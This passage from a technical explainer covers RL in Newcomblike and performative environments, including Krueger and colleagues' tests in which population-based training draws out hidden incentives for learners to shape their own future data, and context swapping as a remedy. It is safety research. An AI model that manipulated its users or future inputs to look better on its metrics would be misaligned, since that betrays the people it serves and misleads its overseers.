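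If the developers then deploy many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks. They cut in front of them more often and give way less. Journeys take much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people already bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

They model such situations as Newcomblike decision processes, which are Markov decision processes whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy's action probabilities as well as on the state and action. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in a Newcomblike one every optimal policy may have to randomise.

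### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains a small prize, and an opaque box contains either a large prize or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the player chooses, a predictor puts the large prize in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box.

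In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the prizes are worth 5 and 10. The predictor knows the policy's probabilities but not which action the policy will draw. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one box with probability p. The rewards are:

| Action | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 15 | 5 |

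Taking one box is therefore worth 10p on average, and taking two is worth 5 + 10p. The expected reward of the policy is

J = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

For any given policy, taking two boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But a higher p makes both actions more valuable, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10.

The following calculation for REINFORCE uses these payoffs but is not in the paper, which studies learners that estimate the values of actions. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as in the earlier two-action policy. The average REINFORCE step is then

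αp(1 − p)[10p − (5 + 10p)] = −5αp(1 − p)

The true derivative of J with respect to θ is 5p(1 − p). With respect to p, the objective has a slope of +5, but REINFORCE follows a slope of −5. The difference of 10 is the term in ∇r, since each action's value rises by 10 as p goes from 0 to 1. REINFORCE omits this term because it compares the two actions only at the current p and doesn't account for how increasing p raises both values.

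Expected updates therefore drive p toward 0 from any starting point. A policy that starts at p = 0.9 earns 9.5 on average, and training brings this down to 5, the lowest expected reward of any policy. The self-driving car has a similar problem if each careful manoeuvre helps it regardless of what other drivers expect, but a reputation for making them harms it more than the manoeuvres help.

The omitted term does not always change the outcome. In Death in Damascus, another puzzle from decision theory, Death predicts which city a traveller will be in and goes there. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and receives 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. If the policy stays with probability p, staying has expected reward 10(1 − p) and fleeing has expected reward 10p, so J = 20p(1 − p). REINFORCE follows 10(1 − 2p), and the full gradient is 20(1 − 2p). Both lead to the optimal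 policy, p = ½.

In both puzzles, the policy's probabilities enter J twice, once through the action and once through the prediction. REINFORCE differentiates only through the action. In Death in Damascus, swapping the action and the prediction leaves the reward unchanged, so the two contributions to the gradient are equal and REINFORCE gives half of the full gradient. In Newcomb's problem, taking two boxes when the prediction is one gives a reward of 15, while taking one box when the prediction is two gives 0. The contribution through the prediction is then larger than the contribution through the action and has the opposite sign.

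### Responses to actions and responses to policies

A policy gradient captures the environment's response if that response depends on the sampled actions and affects the return of the same episode. It misses the response if the environment reacts to the policy's probabilities, because REINFORCE omits the terms in ∇log P and ∇r described in the first section.

Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor foresees the action itself rather than the policy's action probabilities. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever action the policy takes, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking two is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. REINFORCE learns to take one box, and would do so for any accuracy above 75 per cent. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can draw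 its actions pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities.

The prediction still comes before the action, so the action does not cause it, but REINFORCE needs only a stable correlation between the sampled action and the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms reach the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem, as one would expect if the prediction correlates with the action.

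The choice that the policy gradient favours also depends on where episodes end. Suppose the predictor expects the player to repeat the last choice. Taking one box then lowers the current reward by 5 and raises the next round's reward by 10. If many rounds form one episode, the return includes that later gain, and the policy gradient favours one box whenever the discount factor is above ½. If each round is its own episode, the earlier choice gets no credit for the 10, and the policy gradient favours two boxes. Q-learning can still end up cooperating with its past self in a similar game, as the next section describes.

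What the car learns from the same drivers could therefore depend on whether they find out about it during the training episode or before it. If they watch the car for ten minutes and then cut in front of it in the same episode, the delay counts against the careful manoeuvres they saw. If they read about the car before the episode began, the delay is the same whichever manoeuvre the car samples, so the update doesn't count it against any of them.

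### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate Q(s, a) of each action's value and mostly choose the actions with the highest estimates. They show that any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable. The term comes from a doctrine in decision theory that, roughly, a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best given that decision. Here the policy is the decision and the sampled action is the act.

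Let q(a | s) be the true value of action a in state s when the environment responds to policy π. The policy is strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest q. It is weakly ratifiable if, in each state, the actions it takes with positive probability all have the same q, even if an action it never takes has a higher q.

Suppose a learner's policy converges to π. The environment's response then converges too, and the learner's estimates approach the true values under π. If π took an inferior action, or left out a better one that the learner kept exploring, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from π. So π must be strongly ratifiable in the states the learner keeps visiting. The proof requires that the learner take the apparently best action with probability approaching one, and that its estimates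 become accurate if the policy converges. Q-learning with a table of values satisfies the second condition in continuous problems if it keeps exploring and its learning rates are suitable. A learner that stops exploring may miss a better action, so for such learners Bell and colleagues guarantee only weak ratifiability.

Always taking two boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. Every policy that never randomises is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each state, and this includes always taking one box.

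A ratifiable policy can also be bad in a problem with no conflict of this kind. Suppose the reward is 2 if the action and the prediction are both a, 1 if both are b, and 0 otherwise. With p as the probability of a, the expected reward is 3p² − 2p + 1, the same function as in the earlier task where two decisions shared one parameter. Bell and colleagues list three strongly ratifiable policies for this game: p = 0, p = 1 and p = ⅓. The policy p = ⅓ has the lowest expected reward of any policy, and it is a repelling rest point for REINFORCE.

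Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. With one state and two actions, a policy is the probability p of taking the first action. If the first action is no better than the second when p = 0, then p = 0 is ratifiable. If it is no worse when p = 1, then p = 1 is ratifiable. Otherwise the first action is better at p = 0 and worse at p = 1, so by continuity the two actions have equal value at some p in between, and that policy is ratifiable. The general proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If a predictor switches abruptly at a threshold, the problem may have no ratifiable policy.

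The optimal policy may not even be weakly ratifiable. In another of their examples, where p is the probability of taking the first action, the first action is worth 1 − 100(p − ½)² and the second is worth −100(p − ½)². The expected reward is p − 100(p − ½)², which peaks at about 0.50 when p = 0.505. But the first action is always worth 1 more than the second, so REINFORCE would raise p toward 1, where the expected reward is −24, only 1 more than under the worst policy, p = 0.

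### Learning that never settles

A ratifiable policy may exist without any learner reaching it. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small fraction ε of the time, so it never mixes evenly and cannot converge if it keeps exploring. A softmax learner can mix evenly because it chooses actions by applying a softmax to its value estimates divided by a temperature. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that even a softmax learner can fail to reach a ratifiable policy.

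The Repellor Problem has one state and three actions. The expected reward of action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 8788 π(aᵢ)(π(a₁) − ¼)(π(a₂) − ¼)(π(a₃) − ¼)

where a₄ means a₁, and the second term applies only when all three probabilities are at least ¼. The only strongly ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Near that policy, however, the second term makes an action more valuable the more often the policy already takes it. For example, if the probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the values are about 2.00, 1.84 and 1.80. A learner responds by taking the first action even more often, which moves it further from the even mix. Far from the even mix only the first term remains. A policy that nearly always takes a₁ then makes a₃ the best action, and one that nearly always takes a₃ makes a₂ the best.

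Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely fails to converge for a class of learners that includes softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero, if they explore forever and use the same learning rate for every action. The even mix is also the optimal policy. It earns about 2.03, while a policy that takes any action less than a quarter of the time earns at most ⅓. Near the even mix, the full gradient points toward it, but a learner that treats the environment as fixed moves away from it.

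Bell and colleagues plotted the direction in which a softmax learner's policy would change on average in the Repellor Problem, and the arrows near the even mix point away from it. They also simulated two other problems. The first was a version of Death in Damascus in which the traveller receives 5 instead of 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo. Its only ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Softmax learners with a temperature of n^(−a) at step n reliably found this policy when a was small and the temperature therefore fell slowly. More runs failed when it fell faster. They measured the success rate after 5,000 steps, with at least 20,000 runs for each value of a.

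The other problem was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs with a softmax learner, the policy kept oscillating. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the policy also switched between moves, and the periods grew longer over time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither learner converges, but have not proved it.

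Failing to converge can be an advantage in this game. Wins and losses are equally likely, so an even mix loses an average of 3 per round. This is the worst possible result, although the even mix is the only strongly ratifiable policy. The ε-greedy learner in the experiment used ε = 0.01, so the opponent usually copied the learner's current preferred move and the round ended in a draw. The learner's expected loss was about 0.09 per round.

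The share of time that a learner spends on each action may settle even if its policy never does. For one-state problems, Bell and colleagues prove that all actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good when the policy plays only that action. In Newcomb's problem, the two actions earn 10 and 5 when played exclusively, so a learner covered by the theorem cannot divide its time between them in fixed proportions.

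### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* studies the same kind of environment and applies performative prediction's distinction between stable and optimal models to policies. In a one-state problem, a policy is stable exactly when it is strongly ratifiable.

The paper illustrates the gap with two actions worth ½ − εp and ½ + εp, where p is the probability of the first and ε is small and positive. At p = 0 the actions are equally good, so always taking the second is stable and earns ½ per step. The optimal policy, p = ¼, earns ½ + ε/8. REINFORCE would follow the difference between the action values, −2εp, which pushes p toward 0, while the full gradient, ε(1 − 4p), leads to the optimum. The stable policy earns only ε/8 less than the optimum here, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is the worst available.

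For problems with many states, the paper analyses full retraining after each deployment. To make this converge, it subtracts a penalty of ½λ times the sum of squared visit frequencies, counting each pair of state and action separately. Retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

λ > 12|S|^1.5(2εᵣ + 5|S|εₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

where |S| is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how fast the rewards and transitions can change with the visit frequencies. The condition can be very demanding. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be about two million, although the return is at most 10 if no reward exceeds 1. Such a penalty would leave the reward almost no influence on the policy.

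The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's simulations, one agent steered a token across a grid while others could override its moves. Retraining converged with much smaller penalties than the condition requires if the other agents adapted smoothly, but with λ = 1 it failed to converge when they responded too abruptly. Taking a single gradient step between deployments also converged when the steps were small, but diverged when they were large. These steps change visit frequencies rather than policy parameters, and according to the paper, ordinary policy gradient methods might not converge to a stable point.

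*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to problems described by a limited set of features, so the number of samples needed doesn't have to grow with the number of states. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues study several learners whose interests align through a common potential function in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025). They show that independent policy gradient ascent visits at least one joint policy that is approximately stable, with an extra error due to the environment's response.

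Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what is still possible when there is no limit on how the environment responds to the policy. A policy is locally stable if, with the environment held fixed, its gradient is zero or, at the edge of the allowed range, no permitted direction has a positive slope. It is globally stable if no other policy would earn more in that fixed environment. For a mixture, which draws one policy at random for each episode, the corresponding conditions must hold on average over the environments that the drawn policies produce.

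For each state and action, Mandal's algorithm adds to the softmax parameter the action's value multiplied by the share of time spent in that state. An equal mixture of all the policies it produces approaches local stability, even if the environment responds discontinuously. With 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and returns of up to 10, the bound on the remaining gap falls below 1 after about 69,000 deployments.

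In prediction, Farina and Perdomo used mixtures to achieve full stability no matter how the environment responds. Mandal proves that this can be impossible in reinforcement learning. The counterexample is a chain of decisions where a single failure ends the task without reward. One of the two actions is always safe, and the environment sets which one so that the deployed policy fails more often.

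Suppose there are 10 decisions, and the unsafe action fails 20 per cent of the time. One possible mixture contains two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, each leaning toward a different one. This mixture faces both environments equally often. It survives each decision with probability 0.9 and the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. Changing the choice at any one decision gains nothing, because the benefit in one environment cancels the loss in the other. But a policy that always took the first action would survive with certainty in one environment and with probability 0.8¹⁰ in the other, an average of about 0.55. Mandal proves that, for a chain like this, every mixture has a survival probability at least 1/16 lower than some alternative.

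Mandal also shows that mixtures can come close to global stability if the transition probabilities always stay near some fixed reference, even if they change abruptly within that range. A gap proportional to the size of the range may remain. As in prediction, none of these guarantees concerns optimality.

### Estimating the missing term

To reach an optimal policy, a developer must learn how the environment would respond to a different policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that does this by experiment. The algorithm picks a random direction, deploys two policies that differ slightly along it, and compares their returns. Averaging over many directions estimates the full gradient without a model of the environment's response.

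In Newcomb's problem, a developer could estimate the slope by deploying policies with p = 0.51 and p = 0.49. Their expected rewards are 7.55 and 7.45, and dividing the difference by 0.02 gives the correct slope of 5. But individual rewards range from 0 to 15, so the developer would need about 25,000 rounds with each policy to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.05. The predictor would also have to adjust to each policy before the measurements began.

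Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. They add an entropy bonus to the reward. If the bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, every stationary point is optimal for the reward plus the bonus. Their algorithm then finds a policy within ε of that optimum, and the number of policy evaluations it needs grows as ε⁻⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes roughly ten thousand times as many evaluations. Because the objective includes the bonus, the bias discussed earlier for entropy regularisation remains. In a simulation, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining whether or not the score included the bonus.

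Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the missing terms from a model of the response instead. Differentiating the return with every dependence on θ included gives

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ(Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π + γV(sₜ₊₁) ∇log P + ∇r)]

The second term makes transitions to valuable states more likely, and the third raises the rewards. The paper's theorem multiplies ∇log P by the advantage of the current action. This would make the transition term average to zero, because that advantage does not depend on the next state. The paper's algorithm avoids the problem by using the sampled return, which does depend on the next state.

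The algorithm needs formulas for ∇log P and ∇r. Basu and colleagues obtain them by assuming that the policy's parameters also set the rewards and transition probabilities. For example, the reward for an action is a fixed multiple of that action's softmax parameter, within set limits. A developer would not have such formulas for real drivers or customers and would first have to estimate how they respond to the policy. *Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a gradient that avoids differentiating the transition probabilities, but it applies to environment parameters that a designer sets directly.

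In a grid simulation with 20 random seeds, the method of Basu and colleagues reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 iterations, while the repeated retraining they compared it with stayed near 0. A version of retraining that reuses data from earlier deployments also improved little. Both retraining methods seek stable policies, so the result mainly shows how much return can be lost by seeking stability in this environment. Basu and colleagues' method was still changing its policy noticeably at the end.

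The paper's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experiment suggests. For its main class of environments, the bound allows a gap of about R/(1 − γ) between the learned policy's return and the optimal return, where rewards lie between −R and R, although the paper describes the method as converging to optimal policies. That gap is as large as the highest possible return, so a policy with a return of zero could satisfy the bound even if the best policy earned the maximum. For more general environments, the gap shrinks to zero only as the environment stops responding to the policy.

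A learner can also assign values to whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would assign a value of 10 to always taking one box and 5 to always taking two. Bell and colleagues suggest training a network to predict a policy's return from the policy itself, but leave open whether this would be practical.

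*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value across them. The agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The implementation covers only stateless problems with a finite number of outcomes, so it has not been tested on a case like the self-driving car, where most of the environment responds to individual actions and only part responds to the policy.

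## Two tests in which population-based training revealed a hidden incentive

In Newcomb's problem, REINFORCE moves toward the worst policy because it compares actions under the same policy, not policies with each other. An outer loop that selects among learners does compare policies. Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments to test whether adding such a loop changes what myopic learners do. The learners almost never gave up current performance to make their future data more favourable under ordinary training, but they often did when the outer loop was added, even though the performance measure stayed the same.

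### How the outer loop works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method as a way to adjust settings such as the learning rate during training. A group of learners trains in parallel, each with its own parameters and settings. After a fixed number of ordinary training steps, called the interval, the program scores every learner. It replaces each learner in the bottom 20 per cent with a copy of one from the top 20 per cent, parameters and settings included. It then changes the settings at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and ordinary training resumes. Jaderberg and colleagues change the settings only for learners that have just received a copy, while Krueger and colleagues change them for the whole population.

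The inner loop and the outer loop can use different measures. In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models by gradient descent but selected them by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. They require only that the two measures be correlated.

An example with two learners shows the effect of copying. Both should maximise 1.2 − x² − y², starting from x = y = 0.9, but one learner's gradient reduces only x and the other's reduces only y. Alone, each stops at a value of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its update direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying.

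Population-based training can therefore end at parameters that no single learner's updates would reach. Krueger and colleagues point out that it has more control than most outer loops because it selects parameters directly, many times in one run, instead of influencing them only through the settings.

### A forecast that removes later noise

Krueger and colleagues call their environments unit tests. In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and forecasts two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both have mean 0, and y₂ always has variance 1. The variance of y₁ is 0 if the learner's previous forecast for y₂ was above 0.5, and σ² otherwise. The loss is squared error.

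Since no forecast changes either mean, the best forecast for the current step is always 0 for both numbers. Forecasting c for y₂ adds c² to the expected loss. A forecast just above 0.5 therefore adds just over 0.25 to the current step's expected loss and reduces the next step's by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always forecasts 0 for both has an expected loss of 2 per step, and one that always forecasts 0.51 for y₂ has an expected loss of about 1.26.

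This is performative prediction with a delay of one step. A forecast of 0 is stable, but forecasts just above 0.5 do better on the data they produce. The current loss has an average slope of 2c, so gradient descent on it moves the forecast toward 0.

Using the full gradient would not change this. The long-run loss per step is 1 + c² + σ² up to c = 0.5 and 1 + c² beyond it. The loss drops by σ² at c = 0.5 and has slope 2c everywhere else, so the gradient is zero for a learner that starts at 0, and it stays there. An outer loop compares the losses of different learners instead of following a slope, so it can copy one whose forecast happens to be above 0.5.

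In the experiment, the outer loop scored each learner by its loss on the last step of the interval. Learners trained by gradient descent alone passed the test, but those trained with the outer loop often kept their forecast for y₂ above 0.5 when populations were large and intervals were short.

The interval matters because the inner loop keeps shrinking the forecast. With squared errors summed and a learning rate of 0.01, an average gradient step shrinks it by 2 per cent, so a forecast of 0.6 falls below 0.5 in ten steps. If the interval is much longer than that, the advantage has usually disappeared by the time the outer loop scores the learners.

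### A prisoner's dilemma against the last move

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the other unit test, the agent's opponent is its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

In every row, defecting gives ½ more reward on the current step than cooperating. But cooperating raises the reward on the next step by 1, whichever move the agent makes then.

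Let p be the probability of cooperating. With the previous move held fixed, the expected reward falls by ½ for each unit of p. If the agent has used the same p for a while, however, its previous move was also cooperation with probability p, and its expected reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = p/2 − ½

This rises from −½ for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation. The payoffs are those of the earlier Newcomb game, divided by ten and then lowered by 1, and the agent's previous move replaces the prediction.

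Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero. The average update changes the parameter behind p by

−½αp(1 − p)

whatever the previous move was. Training therefore drives p toward 0, where the long-run reward is the lowest that any policy can have. In this test, that is the intended result, because the developers asked for a myopic agent. An agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects, which would mean that training had revealed the incentive to cooperate.

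They also varied the immediate effect of cooperating, β, which is −½ in the main experiments. At β = 0, cooperating has no immediate effect, so the myopic update does not push the agent either way. When β is above 0, cooperating is better both now and later. These versions help distinguish a systematic bias toward far-sighted behaviour from randomness or poor optimisation, either of which could also make an agent cooperate.

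### Results by population size and interval

Krueger and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The agents learned to defect without the outer loop of population-based training, but with it they often cooperated if the population was large and the interval short. In the most favourable settings they cooperated nearly all the time. The outer loop again scored each agent by a single number, its reward on the last step of the interval.

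That number favours cooperation because it depends partly on the previous move, which the same policy usually made. An agent that has kept its p for two steps has an expected score of p/2 − ½, so the more cooperative of two such agents has the higher expected score. REINFORCE receives the same one-step rewards but uses them to compare actions taken after the same previous move, and this comparison favours defection.

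Agents with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 have expected scores of −0.2 and −0.3, but the standard deviation of each score is about 0.55, so a single reward is a noisy measure of which agent is better. Krueger and colleagues explain that a larger population is more likely to contain outliers with exceptionally good far-sighted performance, which then survive and spread. They drew each agent's starting parameter from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of 10 agents typically starts with p at about 0.82, and the most cooperative of 1,000 at about 0.96. REINFORCE also changes the parameter about four times more slowly for the agent at 0.96, because p(1 − p) is smaller.

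Shorter intervals let the outer loop act more times before the inner loop undoes its effect. The agents' learning rates started between 0.01 and 1. At a rate of 0.1, the average REINFORCE update takes roughly 270 steps to lower p from 0.9 to 0.5. An interval of 1 allows about 270 rounds of copying in that time, and an interval of 100 allows only two.

### A longer horizon and a correlation

Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training produces cooperation in two ways. It evaluates agents after many steps, so their scores can include later benefits of earlier moves. It also exploits a correlation between cooperation and reward, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which raises its current reward. They tested each explanation with an algorithm that has only one of these properties.

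To isolate the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that uses REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. Agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. If the move before the interval is fixed, the expected total over T steps depends on p through the term

(T/2 − 1)p

because each of the T moves costs ½ when it is cooperative, and all but the last bring a benefit of 1 within the interval. The slope is −½ for T = 1, so the outer loop then pushes toward defection as well. It is 4 for T = 10 and 49 for T = 100.

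Meanwhile, the inner loop takes T steps with a slope of −½ each, for a total of −5 when T is 10 and −50 when T is 100. With equal learning rates, the inner loop's effect would slightly outweigh the outer loop's, so the outcome depends on the size of the outer loop's steps. In the experiments, an interval of 100 produced more cooperation than an interval of 10, but average cooperation stayed well below the highest levels reached with population-based training.

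A longer horizon cannot explain why population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of 1, where each score covers a single move. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this case with five agents that always cooperate, one of which suddenly switches to constant defection. There is no inner loop, and the program copies the best agent over the worst after every step. The table continues their example for a few more steps, breaking ties arbitrarily:

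| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 over agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 3 over agent 2 |

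Defection spreads once, because the first defector profits from its own earlier cooperation. On step 2 it no longer has that advantage, and the program replaces one defector with a copy of another. Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle then repeats, but according to their reward table, both defectors earn −½ on step 3, less than the 0 the others earn. From step 6 on, all five agents cooperate again.

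Selection at every step can preserve cooperation even when it can't start it. A lone cooperator among constant defectors earns −1 on its first move, and the program immediately replaces it. With two steps between rounds of copying, the same agent would earn −1 and then 0, and its last reward would be the highest in the population. In the experiments, cooperation didn't have to start from a single agent, because the initial policies cooperated half the time on average.

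### Cooperation from myopic Q-learning

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. The agent estimated each action's value as the average of its past rewards, and chose a random action 10 per cent of the time.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, typically on 80 to 90 per cent of steps in the runs plotted individually. In the other 20, it learned to defect. The agent started with one invented memory, in which it had defected after a defection and received −½, and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

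The cooperation comes from pooling rewards across periods of different behaviour. Suppose that exploratory moves choose either action with equal probability. The average rewards are then:

| Preferred action at the time | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better by ½ in both rows. But most of the agent's experience of cooperating comes from when it prefers to cooperate, and much of its experience of defecting comes from when it prefers to defect, so its overall averages for the two actions can be nearly equal. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that appears within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

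In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. Occasional defections during a cooperative period earn ½ and raise the average for defecting until the agent switches to defecting. Repeated defection then earns −½, which lowers the average until the agent switches back. The agent spends most of its time cooperating but never settles on cooperation, which would not be ratifiable. This pattern continued when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though they have not proved that it lasts forever.

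*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports similar cycles between two Q-learners. Each has two dollars and can invest them in a pool, which is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 and split equally. Each earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both gain if both invest. In simulations, the learners coordinated to cooperate over a wide range of settings, switching randomly to defection and back. They could not have been retaliating, because neither had any memory of past play.

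The two control experiments show that either a longer horizon or a correlation can be enough to produce cooperation. They don't show how much each contributes under population-based training when the interval is longer than one step. The Q-learning result is also weaker evidence about ordinary practice than the other result, because it depended on the unusual start.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which requires one copy of the environment for each learner. After every step, each learner moves to the next copy. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts.

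Now the benefit of a cooperative move goes to whichever agent enters that copy next. If an agent cooperates with probability p and the agent before it cooperated with probability q, its expected reward is

q − p/2 − ½

Cooperating lowers an agent's score by ½ and raises a competitor's by 1. Since the outer loop ranks agents against each other, it now favours defection, as REINFORCE does. The same reasoning applies to the prediction test, where the next learner benefits from the reduced noise.

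In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into mostly cooperative behaviour in every run, because an agent's current preference no longer indicated the previous move in its environment.

Some cooperation remained in small populations with short intervals, reaching 20 per cent with 10 agents and an interval of 1. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this, but chance is one possible cause. An agent's score depends heavily on its predecessor's move, so a cooperative agent can reach the top two places by luck and be copied. A few such copies noticeably change the average in a population of 10, but in a population of 1,000, lucky and unlucky agents mostly cancel out.

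The method assumes that the copies are similar and don't influence each other. It didn't work in the same researchers' simulated news recommender, where the copies diverged during training.

### Whether evolution favours far-sighted models

In 2019, Demski and a commenter on the posts about partial agency had discussed a related question. The commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which copy and randomly change the best performers in a population, tend to produce far-sighted models by default, because a trait that improves future performance might be more likely to survive to the end of training than one that helps only now.

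The commenter's example was a model that answers a series of questions. The labels for the first question are random, so no model can do better than chance on it. A large value of one parameter leads to first answers that make the second question easier, but the parameter has no effect on how the model answers the second question. Gradient descent has no tendency to increase this parameter. The commenter argued that an evolutionary algorithm would increase it, because models with a large value would do better on the second question.

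Demski asked why those models in particular would do better. If the whole population answers the same questions, its combined answers to the first question make the second easier for all models equally, with or without the trait, so selection does not favour the models that have it. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the argument.

The experiments of Krueger and colleagues don't contradict Demski's reply, because each agent has its own copy of the environment and benefits from its own earlier moves. If all the agents shared one previous move, a cooperative one would add 1 to everyone's reward, so their ranking would depend only on their current moves, and defectors would always rank above cooperators. Context swapping has much the same effect because it separates the agent that cooperates from the agent that benefits.

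Demski also doubted that evolution could be applied so simply outside a simulator. A robot that learns in the real world without resets cannot try many policies from the same starting point. The training program has to decide which past behaviour deserves credit for each piece of feedback. Demski argued that crediting whichever version of the code was running at the time is already a myopic assumption, and added that a far-sighted trait could later disappear through random mutation. The commenter replied that far-sighted models might still be a concern even if they appeared only temporarily.

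### A different objective or a better optimiser

The researchers changed how they described the effect. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, says that an outer loop can create a hidden incentive. The 2020 paper says that the incentive was present all along and the outer loop reveals it. It emphasises that a learner's behaviour can change completely without any change to its loss or rewards.

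One can describe the two loops as having different objectives. The inner loop raises the expected reward with the previous move held fixed, and this quantity falls by ½ per unit of p. The outer loop selects for the expected reward of a policy that also produced the previous move, which rises by ½ per unit of p. On this description, selection worked, but it optimized an objective that nobody had intended.

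But both loops use the same one-step reward, and both can be seen as ways to increase its average, J = p/2 − ½. They differ in the update rule. REINFORCE follows the fixed-data gradient of J, which leaves out the effect of p on the previous move. Population-based training compares estimates of J for whole policies, so it includes that effect. This description fits the experiments better, since the score was the reward on a single step.

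Cooperation depends on whether the learner that causes a benefit also receives it before the next round of selection, so the outer loop is not merely a better optimiser. Exact gradients or more training steps would make the inner loop reach defection more reliably, and an outer loop of REINFORCE with an interval of 1 also pushes toward defection. Context swapping largely removes the cooperation, even though it leaves the score and the selection procedure unchanged.

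Selection can be short-sighted too. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) criticises the original method as greedy. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, which improves performance later, but selecting by current performance can sacrifice that later gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrives after one step. If it took 50 steps and selection happened every 10, an agent that had just begun to cooperate would go through several rounds of selection with a lower expected score than a defector in the same situation, and could easily be eliminated before the benefit arrived.

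A company can make the same kind of comparison without a formal algorithm. It might give several versions of a myopic system to separate groups of users for a month and keep the version with the best results in the final week. By then, each version would be serving users it had influenced, so the company could favour a version that had made its users easier to satisfy. If every version served a random sample of the same users each day, all the versions would share the benefit of that influence.

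### Proposed tests for other systems

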